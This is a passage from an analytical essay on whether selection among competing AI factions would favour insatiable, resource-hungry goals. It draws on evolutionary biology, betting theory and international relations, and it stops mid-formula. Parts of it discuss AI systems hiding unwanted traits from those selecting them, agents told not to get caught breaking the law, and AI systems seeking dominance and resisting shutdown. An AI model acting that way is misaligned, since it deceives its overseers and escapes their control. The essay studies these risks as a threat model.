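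Carelessness is also risky, because a faction that ignores what its successors want ends up with descendants that want many different things, and some of them may want to attack it. Any goal whose holders work to preserve it will still have holders later. Selection would therefore favour some intermediate amount of care. That amount depends on how much testing slows a faction down, which nobody knows. If testing added 0.1% to the doubling time instead of 10%, the careless rival's lead after 30 years would be only 2%.

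Testing would be quick if an AI system kept its goal in a separate component, because a faction could then carry that component over unchanged and replace everything around it. Researchers can't identify such a component in today's language models. A faction may also need more tests when it adopts a completely new kind of design, because it knows less about how such systems fail. For that reason, carelessness probably helps most while factions are expanding quickly and technology is changing. Once expansion ends, a faction has little to gain from a hasty redesign and could still lose its goal through one.

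### Are there enough generations?

Even a heritable advantage takes time to spread. If one faction in a thousand starts with a goal that gives its holders a 10% advantage in each generation, it takes 72 generations for half the factions to have that goal. With a 1% advantage, it takes almost 700.

When there are only a few factions, luck also matters a great deal. The Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, shows how much. At each step, one faction founds a copy of itself, and factions with an advantage are more likely to do so. Another faction then disappears at random, so the total number stays the same. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a goal held by just one faction eventually spreads to every faction.

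| Advantage in reproduction | Generations to go from 0.1% to half | Chance of taking over among 5 factions | Chance of taking over among 1,000 factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 694 | 20.4% | 1% |
| 10% | 72 | 24% | 9% |
| 100% | 10 | 52% | 50% |

Among a thousand factions, one with a 10% advantage is about ninety times as likely to take over as it would be by chance. Among five, the same advantage raises its probability of takeover only from 20% to 24%. Large factions wouldn't vanish at random, but a contest among a handful of them would still depend heavily on starting positions and early mistakes.

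It also isn't clear that a larger appetite gives a faction any selective advantage. Selection acts on what factions do, so their goals matter only if they change their behaviour. If a patient faction with a modest goal reinvests as much as a paperclip maximiser, the two leave the same number of successors. Small differences in behaviour hardly matter either. A faction that spends a millionth of its output on keeping humans comfortable, and is otherwise identical to its rival, would fall to half its rival's size after about a million doublings, while expanding to use the sun's whole output would take only about 30.

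But keeping humans comfortable might take much more than that. In an all-out race, factions might use so much energy that the Earth became too hot for people, and protecting them would then mean building huge shelters or slowing down. A faction that gave humans only a millionth of its concern wouldn't do either.

There may be far more competition inside a faction than between factions. A large faction could consist of millions of copies, and some of these might start trying to gain more computing power for themselves, much as cancer cells multiply at the body's expense. If one copy in a million began to multiply, and its descendants doubled every month relative to the other copies, they would make up half the faction in about 20 months. A faction has good reason to prevent this, and it can inspect its copies far more closely than a body can inspect its cells. But prevention gets harder with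 distance. A branch around another star would have to wait years for an answer from home, so in practice it would make its own decisions.

This is the more promising setting for selection among AI goals, because it offers large numbers and quick generations. But selection wouldn't necessarily help the faction with the largest appetite, because a paperclip maximiser could lose control of its own copies as easily as anyone else could.

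### Wild animals or dogs?

Hendrycks thinks selection will shape AI goals well before any faction becomes independent, because companies and governments choose which systems to use. In a scenario he calls speculative and far from certain, companies give their AI agents goals, such as running a marketing campaign, and rules, such as "don't break the law". Some less responsible companies change the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they generally do better, and other companies copy them.

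Meanwhile people check the agents' work less and less, because months or years go by without a serious mistake. Eventually the agents design their own successors. The ones with the fewest restrictions improve fastest and drift furthest from what their designers intended. Hendrycks concludes that making some AI systems safe won't be enough, since less altruistic systems will outcompete them.

Hendrycks calls the traits that spread in this way selfish, in an unusual sense of the word. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, applies the term to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that takes over a job and puts people out of work has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it has no idea what a human is. So selfish systems can spread without being insatiable, or without wanting anything at all. Even if Hendrycks is right,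 it takes a further argument to show that AI systems would end up with an unlimited appetite for resources.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders wanted them to be. A dog that bites people may not live long enough to have puppies. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, arguing that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it determines whether selection produces selfish animals or meek ones.

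They class a population as domesticated when humans control its reproduction. AI systems met that definition when the paper was written, because humans decided which ones to build, copy and release. They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for being deadly.

Hendrycks replies that competition limits what the breeders can select for, because a company that insists on safe systems will lose customers to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich point to industries where this didn't happen. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because both passengers and regulators demanded safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some critics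 had expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

These examples show that competition can reward safety when customers and regulators can recognise danger. But an AI's appetite for resources is harder to spot than a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that even the makers of AI systems largely don't understand their inner workings. They argue, however, that breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years, and their selection still wasn't blind.

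Unlike a dog, which doesn't know what its breeder is looking for, an AI system that understood how people were selecting it could hide any trait they disliked. Boudry and Friederich think that using this as an argument for natural selection is circular, since a system would already have to be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. For selection to create selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers noticing and correcting the change.

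That answers the claim that selection creates selfish AI from nothing, but not the weaker claim that selection lets selfishness spread. AI systems might acquire a hidden appetite for resources for some other reason, such as that resources are useful for almost any goal (an argument Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside). If so, people who selected systems by their visible behaviour could not weed it out.

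Domestication describes the period before AI factions exist, because a faction that holds its own resources and builds its own successors is no longer under its breeders' control. Boudry and Friederich compare this to animals going feral. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations.

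Boudry and Friederich doubt that even independent AI systems would leave their evolution to chance. An intelligent system can choose its successors' traits, so it would act as its own breeder. This argument is convincing for a single faction, but when there are several, each can plan only its own successors and none plans the whole population. If the factions that plan for growth expand fastest, their share of the total rises even though every faction chose its goals carefully. Factions could use foresight to stop this selection only by agreeing on limits. How much their goals had changed by then would depend on how many generations had passed.

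### Does competition leave only one winner?

Billions of years of Malthusian competition on Earth have not produced a single organism that devoured everything else. A great many kinds of plankton, for example, coexist in open water that looks much the same everywhere, even though many of them live on the same sunlight and the best competitor might be expected to replace the others.

Part of the reason is that no organism can be good at everything. Energy that goes into growing fast can't also go into armour. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, which can eat it, live on its waste or infect it. The more common a species becomes, the more its enemies gain by specialising in it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

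The same thing could limit an AI faction. Suppose a small faction grows 10 percentage points a year faster than its rivals, but loses two points of this advantage for every ten points of resource share it gains, because more rivals adapt to it as it grows. Its advantage is gone when it holds half of all resources, and its share stays there. With a constant advantage, it would eventually take nearly everything.

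But plankton are better evidence about how many winners competition leaves than about what those winners are like. There are many kinds of plankton, yet all descend from ancestors that kept turning food into offspring, and none has stopped reproducing because it had enough. Competition might likewise leave a thousand AI factions, each with its own way of making a living, that all grow whenever they can. No faction would have hegemony, so the selection argument's conclusion would be false, but the worry about insatiable goals would still have come true.

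The analogy may also fail for large factions. Human empires stop growing partly because their rulers have to rely on other people. A general sent to conquer a province may try to seize power, and officials may keep the taxes they collect. An AI faction could use copies of itself instead. If the copies stayed loyal, the faction could grow far beyond the size at which empires usually break up.

Human beings are a more hopeful example than plankton, because they show that competition can produce goals other than growth. They also evolved by natural selection, yet they care about friendship, fairness and kindness. People who work together can defeat people who don't, so selection favoured feelings that help groups hold together. Even anger helps, because it makes people punish cheats.

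Whether it would do so among AI factions depends on circumstances. Cooperation works best when the parties have roughly equal power, gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. AI factions should find some of this easier than people do, because they could keep perfect records, exchange information very quickly and perhaps inspect each other's workings.

It is less certain that the factions would stay equally powerful. Under constant returns, a faction that reinvests more than its rivals keeps increasing its lead. It may still have reason to cooperate while the others together are stronger, but each rival alone threatens it less and less. Trade could also become less rewarding if every faction had a single narrow goal. A faction that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staples both want the same steel, whereas people have more to offer each other because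 they want many different things at different times.

People and AI factions might also come to cooperate for different reasons. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out, every time, whether they would get away with it, and disliking stealing is easier. A faction that could reliably work this out wouldn't need the dislike. It would cooperate when that served its goals and cheat when it didn't. And if factions could inspect each other so thoroughly that cheating never worked, an honest faction would have no advantage over one that would cheat if it could. AI factions could then cooperate much better than people do without coming to value cooperation, and they might still want as much as before.

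## What does an unlimited appetite cost the faction that has it?

An insatiable faction can ruin itself before any rival does. The selection argument rests on the assumption that nothing offsets the advantage of reinvesting more, but a faction that always wants more may also take larger risks and put too few resources into its own survival. Some of these dangers come from bad planning, so a clever faction would avoid them. Others follow from the goal itself, and a faction would accept them even if it foresaw them.

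### Staking everything

A faction that values outcomes in proportion to the resources it ends up with is indifferent to a fair double-or-nothing bet on everything it owns, so it accepts any such bet with better odds. Suppose it can bet at even money on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. The coin could stand for any venture that might multiply the faction's resources or destroy the faction, such as a surprise attack or a switch to an untested design.

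Staking everything raises the faction's expected resources by 20% a round, so it stakes everything each round until it loses. It has a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds, in which case it holds 1,024 times what it started with. Its expected resources after ten rounds are 6.2 times its starting amount, all of which comes from the outcome in which it wins every round.

In 1956 John Kelly worked out what fraction of one's wealth to stake for the fastest long-run growth. For this kind of coin, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains, the fraction is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. If p is 60%, the Kelly rule is to stake 20%. Six wins and four losses then multiply wealth by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22, which is growth of about 2% a round.

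How much a faction wants to stake depends on its curvature, η. It will raise its stake f until a little more would gain as much value after a win as it would cost after a loss, weighted by the chances of each:

0.6(1 + f)^(−η) = 0.4(1 − f)^(−η).

The table gives the results. A typical run is one in which exactly 60% of the bets win.

| Curvature η | Stake | Expected growth per round | Growth per round in a typical run | Multiple after 100 typical rounds |
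|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (proportional value) | 100% | 20% | ruin | 0 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 38% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 0.9% | 2.4 |

Under the Ramsey rule, lower curvature (η) helped patient factions grow. With repeated gambling, the best curvature is 1, and a faction with a lower one bets too much. But a goal with an η of 1 is still insatiable, and a faction with that goal outgrows the satiable factions in the last two rows. Repeated gambling therefore removes the factions with the largest appetites without favouring satiable ones.

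Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, claims to prove something similar for whole populations: a population whose attitude to risk has an η other than 1 will almost certainly disappear relative to one with an η of 1. Blume and Easley note that even traders who follow perfectly rational investment rules can lose everything to traders whose rules no rational person would choose.

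### Would a clever faction follow the Kelly rule?

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Paul Samuelson accepts that over enough rounds a Kelly bettor will almost certainly beat someone who bets according to his own taste for risk, but he doesn't think this is a reason to bet like Kelly. A faction that wants the largest expected number of paperclips would be making a mistake by its own standards if it staked only 20%, so intelligence won't protect it from this disadvantage.

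Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) show how general the problem is in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. Over a long period, the share of good years will almost certainly be close to the expected share. But an investor who maximises expected value usually has to plan for a different share, one that will almost never occur, because the gains or losses in that case are enormous.

In one example, a stock gains 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the other 5%, while cash always loses 3%. An investor who values every extra dollar equally puts everything in the stock and expects growth of 5.5% a period. In a typical run, with five crashes in every hundred periods, the stock grows by only about 1% a period. Nearly all the investor's expected wealth comes from runs with unusually few crashes.

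A second investor has an unlimited appetite and a strong fear of ruin. The investor values wealth w at w − 1/w, which is close to w when w is large but falls without limit as w approaches zero. Eden and colleagues calculate that this investor would put about 87% in the stock. In a typical run of 100 periods, the investor ends up with 4.8 times the starting wealth, compared with 2.7 times for one without that fear. So an insatiable faction can avoid the worst gambles if its goal also makes losing everything extremely bad.

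The fearful investor can do better still by splitting the money at the start into two funds that never mix, one managed for very good luck and the other for very bad luck. Splitting the money doesn't raise the long-run growth rate of the fearless investor's expected wealth. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't accept even a slightly lower growth rate to keep a separate reserve.

Eden and colleagues leave open whether it is rational to base one's choices on such unlikely events. The answer doesn't affect selection among factions, because a faction that loses everything is eliminated whether or not its bets were reasonable.

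### How many gamblers does it take?

If ten factions each stake everything on their own coin every round, the chance that any of them survives ten rounds is about 6%. With a thousand such factions, about six would survive on average, and together they would hold roughly 6,200 times what one faction started with. A thousand Kelly bettors would together hold about 1,480 times one faction's starting amount on average. The few survivors that staked everything would therefore own around four fifths of the two groups' combined wealth, even though more than 99% of the factions that bet this way had failed.

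Ten rounds later, there is a 4% chance that any gambler is left. Having ten times as many gamblers delays this by only four or five rounds.

Blume and Easley found a mistake of this kind in finance. DeLong and colleagues had argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could prosper as a group, because a lucky few would make up for the many who did badly. Blume and Easley replied that this argument works only with an infinite number of traders. With any finite number, the share held by each overconfident trader, and by the group as a whole, eventually shrinks towards zero.

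Whether gambling factions beat cautious ones depends on how many gamblers there are and how many bets they make before the contest ends. If a handful of factions each made dozens of all-or-nothing bets, almost certainly all of them would be ruined, but if thousands made only a few each, some would probably win hugely. In *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (2023) find that random growth eventually leaves nearly all wealth with people who happened to be lucky, so we might learn little about a faction's strategy from its dominance.

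### Shared and individual risks

Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, describes a population that each year has an even chance of doubling or dropping to zero. Its expected size stays constant, although no possible outcome matches that average. If each member instead faced those odds separately, about half would die and the rest would double in number, so a large population would stay about the same size.

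The first kind of risk is shared and the second is individual. Robson (1996) shows in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* that evolution should make animals more willing to take individual risks than shared ones. Heller and Nehama summarise the literature as finding that a population grows fastest if its members act as if they had an η of 1 for shared risks and 0 for individual risks.

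A faction with an η of 0, the paperclip maximiser's attitude to risk, escapes the penalty for gambling if it can turn shared risks into individual ones. Suppose the faction consists of a million copies, and each stakes its part of the faction's resources on its own coin toss. About 600,000 copies win. The faction then divides the winnings equally among a million copies and repeats the process. It grows by 20% a round, usually to within a fifth of a percentage point, with practically no danger of ruin. Without the redivision, the last copy would probably lose everything after about 27 rounds.

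But a cautious faction would do the same, because spreading its bets removes the danger it was worried about. Individual risks therefore neither penalize the faction with the largest appetite nor give it much of an advantage.

An AI faction's risks probably would not be independent. Copies of one system would tend to make the same mistakes, and a flaw that an enemy found in one would probably exist in all of them. If the million copies all depended on the same coin in one round out of ten, the faction would have a 4% chance of ruin per round. It would have a 66% chance of surviving ten rounds and a 13% chance of surviving fifty. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, argue that selection can seem to act on groups simply because some individuals face the same risks, even if they never cooperate. Identical copies in a faction could likewise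 survive or be destroyed together, even if they acted independently.

According to *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, a population that faces shared shocks has to vary its behaviour so that some members survive, whereas if shocks hit members individually, they can all safely behave alike. Biologists call this variation bet-hedging. Desert plants do it by leaving some seeds dormant even in good years, so that one drought can't kill them all.

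*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (Okabe and Yoshimura, 2022) gives an example with cabbage butterflies. In a good field, a butterfly's line has a two-thirds chance of growing fivefold each generation and a one-third chance of shrinking to 0.5% of its size because grazing animals destroy nearly all the eggs. In a poor field, the line always shrinks to 70% of its size. A butterfly that lays all its eggs in the good field has the highest expected growth, about 3.3-fold a generation, but its line typically halves each generation. One that uses only the poor field also dies out. If a butterfly lays 62% of its eggs in the good field and the rest in the poor one, its line typically grows by about 45% a generation.

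Okabe and Yoshimura also calculate how to make extinction least likely, which requires more caution. The butterfly should then lay only 41% of its eggs in the good field. For the 60% coin, their rule is not to bet at all. A faction that followed this rule would lose nothing on the coin, but a Kelly bettor would outgrow it.

The rule that shared risk is worse has exceptions. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, identify conditions under which shared risk in the fertility of the young makes a population grow faster.

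An insatiable faction could easily use bet-hedging too, but a faction with strictly proportional goals would hedge only if that raised its expected total. In the butterfly's position, it would choose the good field every time.

### When would the hungriest faction stop gambling?

So far, winning has doubled what the faction ends up with, but that may not be true in a finite region of space. If a patient paperclip maximiser has no rivals and doubles its resources every year anyway, winning the coin toss only lets it fill the region a year sooner. It would be foolish to accept a 40% chance of losing everything for that.

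Rivals make the gamble attractive again, because a faction that doubles early may claim space that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Suppose each faction's final share of the region equals its share of all resources when the betting stops, and that the winnings come from outside, so the rivals keep what they have. A faction with a share x that wins the toss then has a share of

2x/(1 + x).

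At a 60% chance of winning, the gamble is worth taking only if the faction holds less than 20% of all resources. A faction with 1% would nearly double its share by winning, but a faction with 50% would rise only to 67%, which doesn't justify a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. The largest insatiable factions would therefore be fairly cautious, even without a fear of ruin.

This weakens the case that gambling protects the world from insatiable factions. Imagine ten of them with 1% of all resources each, while cautious factions hold the other 90% and don't grow. Each of the ten gambles until it is ruined or holds more than 20%, which takes five wins in a row. Each has about an 8% chance of winning all five, so there is a 55% chance that at least one does. It would then hold about a quarter of all resources and stop betting. But it would need five favourable chances to double in quick succession,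 and these may be rare.

An all-or-nothing prize can also make satiable factions reckless. If a faction has 5 units and needs 10 to build the one thing it wants, and half of it would be worthless, the faction will take a double-or-nothing bet even at terrible odds. In biology, simulations in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* likewise gave different results when only individuals above a cut-off could reproduce than when everyone reproduced in proportion to success.

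### Growth against survival

A faction can run a high risk of ruin without making large bets. Fast growth may involve skipping safety tests, relying on new technology or frightening rivals, and each could add a little danger every year.

In a simple example, a fast faction grows at a continuous rate of 0.70 a year and has a 10% yearly hazard of destruction, while a slow one grows at 0.60 with a hazard of 2%. Each faction's expected resources grow at its growth rate minus its hazard, which is 0.60 for the fast faction and 0.58 for the slow one. After 20 years, the fast faction's expected resources are about 1.5 times the slow one's, but its chance of surviving that long is only 13.5%, compared with 67% for the slow faction.

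| After 20 years | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the slow faction survives | 58% |
| Only the fast faction survives | 4% |
| Both survive, and the fast one is 7.4 times as large | 9% |
| Neither survives | 29% |

The slow faction is therefore more likely to win a contest between two. But as with the coin, having many factions helps the fast type. If there were a hundred factions of each type and their dangers were independent, about 14 fast ones and 67 slow ones would survive, and the fast ones would hold about 60% of all resources.

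A paperclip maximiser that saw these figures would choose fast growth as long as it could keep growing, because it would accept one more percentage point of hazard for one more of growth. It could choose differently if it expected growth to end. The fast faction would take about 30 years to complete the 30 doublings to the sun's whole output and has a 5% chance of getting there, while the slow one would take about 35 years and has a 50% chance. A patient maximiser would gladly accept the five-year delay unless it had rivals, in which case it would have to weigh the delay against what they might claim in the meantime.

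Partial disasters are much less serious than total ones. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes changes in birth and death rates from natural disasters that cut a population all at once. A faction that doubles yearly soon makes up a 90% loss, though rivals that escaped the disaster keep their lead. No faction can recover from losing everything. A small, well-hidden reserve therefore matters far more to a faction's survival than its size suggests, provided that whatever destroys the rest can't reach it.

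Plants show a similar trade-off between growing fast and living long. Weeds such as dandelions mature quickly, scatter their seeds widely and take over bare ground. Trees grow slowly and put much of their energy into wood and roots, but they eventually shade out many of the weeds. In the 1960s the ecologists Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson distinguished selection for rapid increase, which matters most in empty habitats, from selection for doing well in crowded ones. Many species don't fit neatly on a scale between the two. An oak, for example, lives for centuries but also drops thousands of acorns.

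By analogy, reckless growth would help a faction while there was plenty of unclaimed space and become a handicap once the space filled up. But unlike a dandelion, which can't turn into an oak, an AI faction could expand quickly at first and rebuild itself for defence later, if it survived the first stage. An insatiable faction has as much reason as any other to plan that change. Once growth ended, though, locusts, which want only growth, would have little reason to preserve what they had.

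### What reinvestment leaves out

A faction that reinvests all its output has none left for defence, so no sensible faction with dangerous rivals would reinvest that much. Even a paperclip maximiser has a strong motive to protect its resources, because they are no use to it if someone takes them.

The maximiser would still devote less to defence than some of its rivals. Suppose devoting 5% of output to defence reduces a faction's growth rate from 0.70 to 0.665. The maximiser would do this only if it lowered the yearly hazard by more than 3.5 percentage points. A satiated faction that cared only about lasting would do it to lower the hazard by even 0.1 points, because it has no better use for the growth. This difference comes from their goals, so more intelligence wouldn't remove it.

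An insatiable faction is also likely to neglect research that takes a long time to produce results. If ordinary reinvestment doubles resources every year, a project that yields its only return after ten years has to return more than 1,024 times what went into it. But a discovery that makes everything more productive can be worthwhile with a much smaller gain. A faction that spends 1% of its output on research for ten years falls about 7% behind. If the research then raises the output of every unit by 10%, the faction catches up in a year and pulls ahead after that. A clever insatiable faction would fund this research unless it expected the contest to end within about eleven years.

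Eden and colleagues find that an investor with constant curvature shouldn't give up any of its long-run growth rate to learn exactly how many good and bad years lie ahead. Its plan already depends on a single unlikely future, and knowing what to do in the others adds too little expected value to affect the growth rate. This also holds for satiable goals with a constant η above 1, so factions with unlimited appetites aren't the only ones with reason to neglect forecasting. The fearful investor would give up some growth for a forecast, unless splitting its money into two funds had already given it the same benefit.

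A faction can easily undervalue supervision if it looks only at its own growth rate and not at its share of total resources, because skimping on supervision creates rivals. Suppose that supervising all its copies and distant holdings would take 5% of a faction's output, and that without supervision 3% of its resources would break away every year. Its loyal resources would grow at 0.67 a year without supervision, slightly faster than the 0.665 it would manage with it. But after 20 years, if the breakaway parts had grown equally fast, they would hold 45% of the combined total. The faction would be as rich as it would have been with supervision, but it would face opponents that together were nearly as large as itself.

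### Imperial overstretch

Human empires are the closest historical parallel to a faction that acquires more than it can hold. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that states need wealth to support military power and usually need military power to gain and protect wealth. A state that takes on too many commitments must divert resources from investment to defence, which weakens the economy that pays for both. Kennedy called this imperial overstretch and warned that the United States was at risk of it.

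Unlike a faction that neglects defence, Kennedy's great powers spent too much on protecting what they had. Overstretch of this kind would lower a faction's reinvestment rate as it expanded. If that happened to every large faction, the argument that faster growth leads to eventual control would be much weaker.

Critics doubted that Kennedy's thesis explained America's position. The political scientist Samuel Huntington replied in 1988 that high consumption threatened American strength more than military spending did, which is closer to what the selection argument implies. Joseph Nye, another political scientist, attributed much of America's relative decline to other countries' recovery from the Second World War. The Soviet Union carried a heavier military burden on a smaller economy and collapsed in 1991, but its economy had so many other problems that its fall is weak evidence for the thesis.

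Whether an AI faction would overstretch depends partly on how its territory is laid out. If it holds a compact region of space and needs to guard only the border, expansion makes defence easier because the border grows more slowly than the volume. A region with eight times the volume has only four times the surface. Scattered holdings are harder to defend. If a rival can attack any one of ten star systems with its whole force, and the systems are too far apart to help one another, each needs a garrison that can withstand that force alone. The faction would then need up to ten times as much for defence as its rival needs for attack, unless defenders have a large natural advantage.

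A clever paperclip maximiser would not try to hold a star system that took more resources to guard than it would ever yield, because that would mean fewer paperclips in the end. It would leave the system alone, or strip it quickly and move on. Empires often found it hard to give up territory, partly because rulers cared about prestige and officials had careers to protect. A faction without those motives could retreat more easily, although it might still hold a worthless system if giving it up would make rivals think it was weak.

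## Can less hungry rivals contain or bargain with a faction that keeps growing?

Rivals can foresee the rise of a faction that grows fast and avoids ruining itself. In the earlier example, a faction that starts with 1% of all resources and reinvests everything, while its rivals reinvest 90%, needs 35 years to reach a tenth of the total. Its rivals could use that time to join forces against it or strike a deal while they are still stronger.

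### Coalitions

According to balance-of-power theory, a standard idea in international relations, states tend to join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them. Kenneth Waltz, who gave the best-known modern version in 1979, argued that this happens even if no state aims for a balance, because each is trying to survive. The usual example is Napoleon's France, which the other European powers fought in one coalition after another until they defeated it.

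Balancing has a worse record elsewhere. In China, the state of Qin conquered its last six major rivals between 230 and 221 BC, although they had had generations of warning. Qin used bribes and separate deals to break up the alliances against it. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues, 2007) drew on eight case studies from more than 2,000 years of history and found no general tendency towards balance.

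Coalitions can fail because each member would rather let the others do the fighting. Suppose nine factions could stop a tenth by contributing one unit each, and success would be worth three units to each of them. The coalition would gain 18 units overall, or two per member, but a member that stayed out while the others succeeded would gain three.

Satiable factions have an extra weakness as allies. If a leader has 40 units and twelve satisfied rivals have 5 each, the rivals together outweigh the leader by 60 to 40. But the leader can promise to leave each rival alone if it stays out of the fight, and a rival that believes the promise has no reason to join. The leader can then attack them one at a time, with eight times the resources of each victim. A rival paperclip maximiser would be a more willing ally because it would want a share of the loser's resources, though it might then become the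 next threat.

AI factions might see through such promises more easily than the rulers of ancient China did, especially if they could inspect the leader's goals. But they might not react to every kind of growth. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that Europe's great powers tended to ally against the strongest land power but not against the leading sea power, probably because a navy threatens its neighbours' territory less than an army does. By analogy, rivals might tolerate a faction that expanded only into empty space, until it was too strong to stop.

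Defenders might leave space to a rival by choice. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers AI systems that protect people from hostile AI. Police forces, armies or governments would control these systems, and settling space might fall outside their mandate, so an AI without such limits could outgrow them. A commenter on the piece suggests that an AI on Earth could wreck a rival's giant space laser with a projectile that took far fewer resources to build. But the commenter accepts that the Earth can supply much less energy than a swarm of collectors around the sun, so the defenders' advantage probably wouldn't last.

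### Attack and defence

How soon a coalition has to act depends on whether attacking takes more resources than defending, known as the offence-defence balance. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* gives the usual examples: mountains favour defence, open country favours attack, and a new weapon such as the machine gun can shift the balance.

Suppose strength is proportional to resources, and an attacker needs *a* times as many resources as the defender to win. Then the other factions together can defeat a growing faction while its share of resources is below 1/(1 + *a*), and it can defeat them all once its share is above *a*/(1 + *a*). The last column of the table assumes, as before, that resources double yearly at full reinvestment, and that the growing faction reinvests 100% while the others reinvest 90%.

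| What an attacker needs, compared with the defender | The others can defeat the growing faction while its share is below | It can defeat all the others once its share is above | Years from one share to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 67% | 33% | – |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Three times as much | 25% | 75% | 32 |
| Ten times as much | 9% | 91% | 66 |

When attack has the advantage, as in the top row, a faction with between 33% and 67% conquers the others if it strikes first and loses everything to them if they do. That gives rivals a strong reason to act early and the growing faction a reason to act before they do.

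If an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win, the coalition has to act before the growing faction holds a quarter of all resources. After that, neither side could defeat the other for another 32 years, provided the coalition stays united. To defeat the coalition, the faction would have to go from a quarter of all resources to three quarters, which takes a ninefold improvement in its position relative to the others. The 30 doublings it would take to reach the sun's whole output would improve that position only eightfold, so its growth could end just short of hegemony. Against rivals that reinvest only half their output, however, the faction would go from a quarter to three quarters in about six years, well before it reached that limit.

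A disunited coalition loses this protection. Even if an attacker needs three times the defender's resources, a faction with 15% of all resources can conquer a neighbour that has 5%.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. The commenter argued that reaching distant places quickly takes a great many resources, so whoever gets to a place first can protect it with a small fraction of what it holds there.

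Distance would greatly help the defender in a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. A laser beam would arrive five million years after the light used to aim it left the target. The beam could still hit stars, which move predictably, but a habitat that changed course at random could be almost anywhere by then. A projectile could steer as it approached. But at 90% of the speed of light, it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defender would only have to nudge it off course. Invaders who wanted to land would have to carry fuel for braking, and the braking would reveal them.

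These advantages mostly disappear at short range, where AI factions would start out. Light takes about four hours to travel from the sun to Neptune, and in orbit around the Earth everything is close together with little to hide behind. Inkstick argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence even there. But the evidence from intergalactic distances is little help in predicting who would win a war inside one solar system.

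Defence could also slow a faction's growth. The commenter acknowledges that the most efficient giant structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack. A cautious faction would then have to build less efficient ones, while a faction that ignored the danger would grow faster until someone attacked it.

A weapon that destroyed everything would upset all these calculations. Physicists think that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a bubble of a more stable state could form and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. This is called vacuum decay. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that anyone could trigger it deliberately at around 25%, while the commenter puts it at 40%. The paper rates it as very unlikely with the resources of one solar system. If it is possible, a faction with a tiny share of resources could end the contest for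 everyone, and no faction's hegemony would be secure unless it policed all of its territory.

### A bargain both sides prefer

Conflict wastes resources, so the factions may gain by avoiding it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a modest faction hold 100 units between them. The modest faction is content with 5 units and places no value on having fewer. A war would destroy 20 units, and the winner would take the other 80. The maximiser has a 60% chance of winning.

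War gives the maximiser an average of 48 units and the modest faction a 40% chance of contentment. If they split the 100 units 95 to 5, the maximiser gets nearly twice as much and the modest faction is certain to be content. The maximiser would gain from any deal that left it with more than 48 units, so the modest faction could ask for up to 52, though it would use anything beyond 5 only to protect those 5.

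Protection for the modest faction matters a great deal. If that faction starts with 40 units, the deal requires it to hand over 35. The maximiser then has 19 times as much as its rival and still wants more, so it is hard to see what would stop it from taking the remaining 5.

The political scientist James Fearon analysed this difficulty as a "commitment problem" in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides can both prefer a deal to war and still fight, because one of them can't credibly promise to keep the deal once it is stronger. In one of his examples, Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Soviet Union invaded. The islands mattered little in themselves, but giving them up could have made it harder for Finland to resist further demands.

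In the example, the modest faction should accept the deal only if it thinks the maximiser is more than 40% likely to keep its word. If it waits until the maximiser has outgrown it and its own chance of winning a war has fallen to 10%, it will have to accept promises that will probably be broken. A faction that expects this may fight now, even though war would leave both sides worse off.

The modest faction doesn't need to match the maximiser's strength to be safe, however. Suppose that a second war, after the deal, would destroy d units, and that the maximiser would win it with probability p. It would end up with an average of

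p(100 − d)

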